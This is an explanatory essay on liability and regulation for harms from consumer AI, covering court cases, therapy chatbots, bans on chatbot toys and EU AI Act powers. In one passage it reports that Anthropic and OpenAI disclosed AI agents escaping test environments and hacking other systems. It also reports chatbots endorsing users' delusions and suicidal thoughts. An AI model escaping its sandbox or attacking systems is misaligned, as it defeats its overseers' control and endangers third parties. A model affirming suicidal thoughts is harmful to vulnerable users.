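A customer can sometimes recover the cost of bad advice in court. The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in early 2024. A grieving passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him to book at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The real policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

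Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline had to take reasonable care that the information on its website was accurate, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It ordered the airline to pay compensation.

This puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the mistake. Air Canada could have checked the chatbot against its own policy, while the passenger had little reason to look for another page that contradicted the chatbot. The case was also unusually easy to prove, because the correct answer was in writing and the loss was a known sum. A user whose chatbot recommended a poor investment would have to show what the chatbot advised, that relying on the advice was reasonable, and that the advice rather than the market caused the loss.

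### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability proceed. The judge treated the app as a product and declined to dismiss the case on the ground that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

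That ruling matters because a product's maker can be liable for defective design or for failing to warn of dangers, but it only allowed the case to continue. The parties later settled, so no court ruled on whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. A settlement can compensate a family, but it leaves other parents and developers without an answer to either question.

The contract most users accepted would also make it harder for them to get compensation. According to The AI Downside, Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could claim at most $120, even if a wrong answer about tax had cost them $5,000. British and European courts can strike down unfair terms of this kind, but a customer has to spend time and money to find out whether a court would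 do so. AI companies' terms also typically rule out class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together.

The European Union dropped a planned law on AI liability in 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier by treating software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but it would not help someone whose only loss was money spent on bad advice.

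### State attorneys general

American state attorneys general can act for people who would never sue. According to a law firm's analysis reported in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), they are applying old laws against deceptive selling to AI, along with rules on professional licences, privacy and advertising. One priority is AI that companies present as a replacement for a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Regulators generally do not object when a licensed professional uses the same technology as an aid. The analysis describes Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as a landmark.

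This approach needs no new law and leaves honest sellers alone. A false claim is also easier to prove than a psychological injury. But the approach has a similar weakness to the 1912 ban on fraudulent cures, which dealt with what sellers promised rather than whether the medicine worked. A company could stop calling its chatbot a therapist without changing how the chatbot behaves, and lonely people might still use it as one.

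### Chatbots that people use as therapists

Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026) heard evidence of this gap. One witness argued that the greatest risks in mental health came from products that the public uses as if they were therapists but that fall just outside medical device rules, rather than from AI already regulated as a medical device. Another witness, Til Wykes, testified that models instructed to behave like therapists succeeded only about 45% of the time, no better than general chatbots. That figure would be more informative beside one for human therapists, but Wykes also described chatbots agreeing with delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts.

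Some American states have written rules for these products. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, although licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. The ban applies to what a company offers as therapy, so it may not cover a general chatbot that a patient confides in.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates how companion chatbots behave. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over a harm that is real but hard to value in money. The law leaves lonely adults free to judge for themselves whether to use a companion chatbot, but a reminder every three hours may do little for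 someone already dependent on one.

### Stopping sales until a product is safe

In September 2026 California's governor signed a four-year ban on making or selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. New York followed in November with a five-year ban on toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February. Amazon told KQED that it would not sell the toys in California once California's ban took effect (*Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*).

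The case for acting before AI toys are sold is strong. The child who uses the toy can't judge it, the parent who buys it may be in another room, and any developmental harm could take years to appear. R. J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on the toys, warned that nobody would know all the long-term effects until the first generation of children raised with them had grown up.

A ban with a fixed end date is still blunter than the rules for medicines. A drug company can win approval by submitting trials, but as Giella describes them, neither toy law lets a toy go on sale early by passing a test. A six-year-old in California will be ten when the ban ends, which is the top of the age range for Miko's robot. Peltzman's complaint that drug approval kept out useful products therefore applies to the toys too, although a child who goes without a talking robot loses much less than a patient who goes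 without a medicine.

Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reported in November that 52 MPs and peers wanted chatbot toys off sale until someone had proved them safe. The demand leaves open who would test the toys and how safe they would have to be. Testers can find dangerous answers, but no number of good conversations proves that a toy will never give one. Regulators would therefore have to set an acceptable failure rate, such as one unsuitable answer in 10,000 conversations, and justify it to parents whose children heard such answers.

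A House of Commons committee asked for safety evidence from the makers of the most advanced models too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release, no power to stop a release, and no adequate redress for people harmed. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models with companies' cooperation, but it can't insist on seeing a model before release, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the company's.

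### The EU's powers over AI models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for a small company, reaching 15% for one with a turnover of €100 million, although the Commission does not have to impose the maximum.

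Despite these powers, a company can release a model without premarket approval from the Commission. The first major test of the powers may be a formal investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open one, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

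No customer could have prevented those incidents by choosing a chatbot more carefully. Subscribers can judge how well a model writes letters, but they can't tell whether it would help someone else attack a power station. For this reason, California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027.

### The dispute over new rules

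Matt Perault of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. He points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer without regulating how people make hammers. Large companies can afford lawyers to handle complicated rules for developers, but startups can't, so such rules could leave consumers with fewer products. He would rather train prosecutors to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trading. His firm stands to gain if startups face fewer rules, but the EU's minimum ceiling for fines illustrates that the cost to small companies is real.

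*How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes state bills that would make companies assess in advance whether AI might discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The institute likens rules for AI developers to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed its books. The paper also cites an estimate that the EU's AI Act would typically add 5% to 15% to what companies spend on AI. That estimate predates ChatGPT and concerns a different law, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of the state bills.

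R Street also predicts that managers afraid of lawsuits would stop employees from experimenting with AI. Their companies would then lose much the same evidence about which tools help as companies that make AI compulsory.

The library comparison works when a user harms somebody else, but not so well for the Alilo rabbit, where the customer's child is at risk and the company chose what to put in the toy. Perault's principle allows for this, since he would hold a company responsible if it used a computer to harm a consumer. But somebody has to discover and prove the harm, and a three-year-old who hears something disturbing from a toy may not be able to tell anyone.

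The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, wants more protection. Its *Kitchen Table AI Policy* puts privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety and affordability ahead of the industry's wishes. In *From AI Chatbots to Fake Sellers*, the federation adds that a business should not escape responsibility for its information because an AI produced it. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took the same view, and Perault would probably agree. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a company should have to do before anyone has been harmed.

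Some conservatives also want to act earlier. In the Washington Examiner, Joel Thayer argues that governments waited too long to regulate social media, and that a few companies had entrenched their power by then. He favours targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access over heavy regulation. The comparison with social media supports collecting evidence early, but it doesn't show which rule would have worked. Australia's minimum age for social media came late and has proved hard to enforce.

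In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on institutions than on any single law. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. By that reasoning, Britain could gain more from a consumer regulator able to test a new toy within a week than from a stricter definition of a safe toy. The regulator would need engineers, a budget for repeated tests and the power to demand information from manufacturers. Legislators would have to grant all of these before the next popular product arrived.
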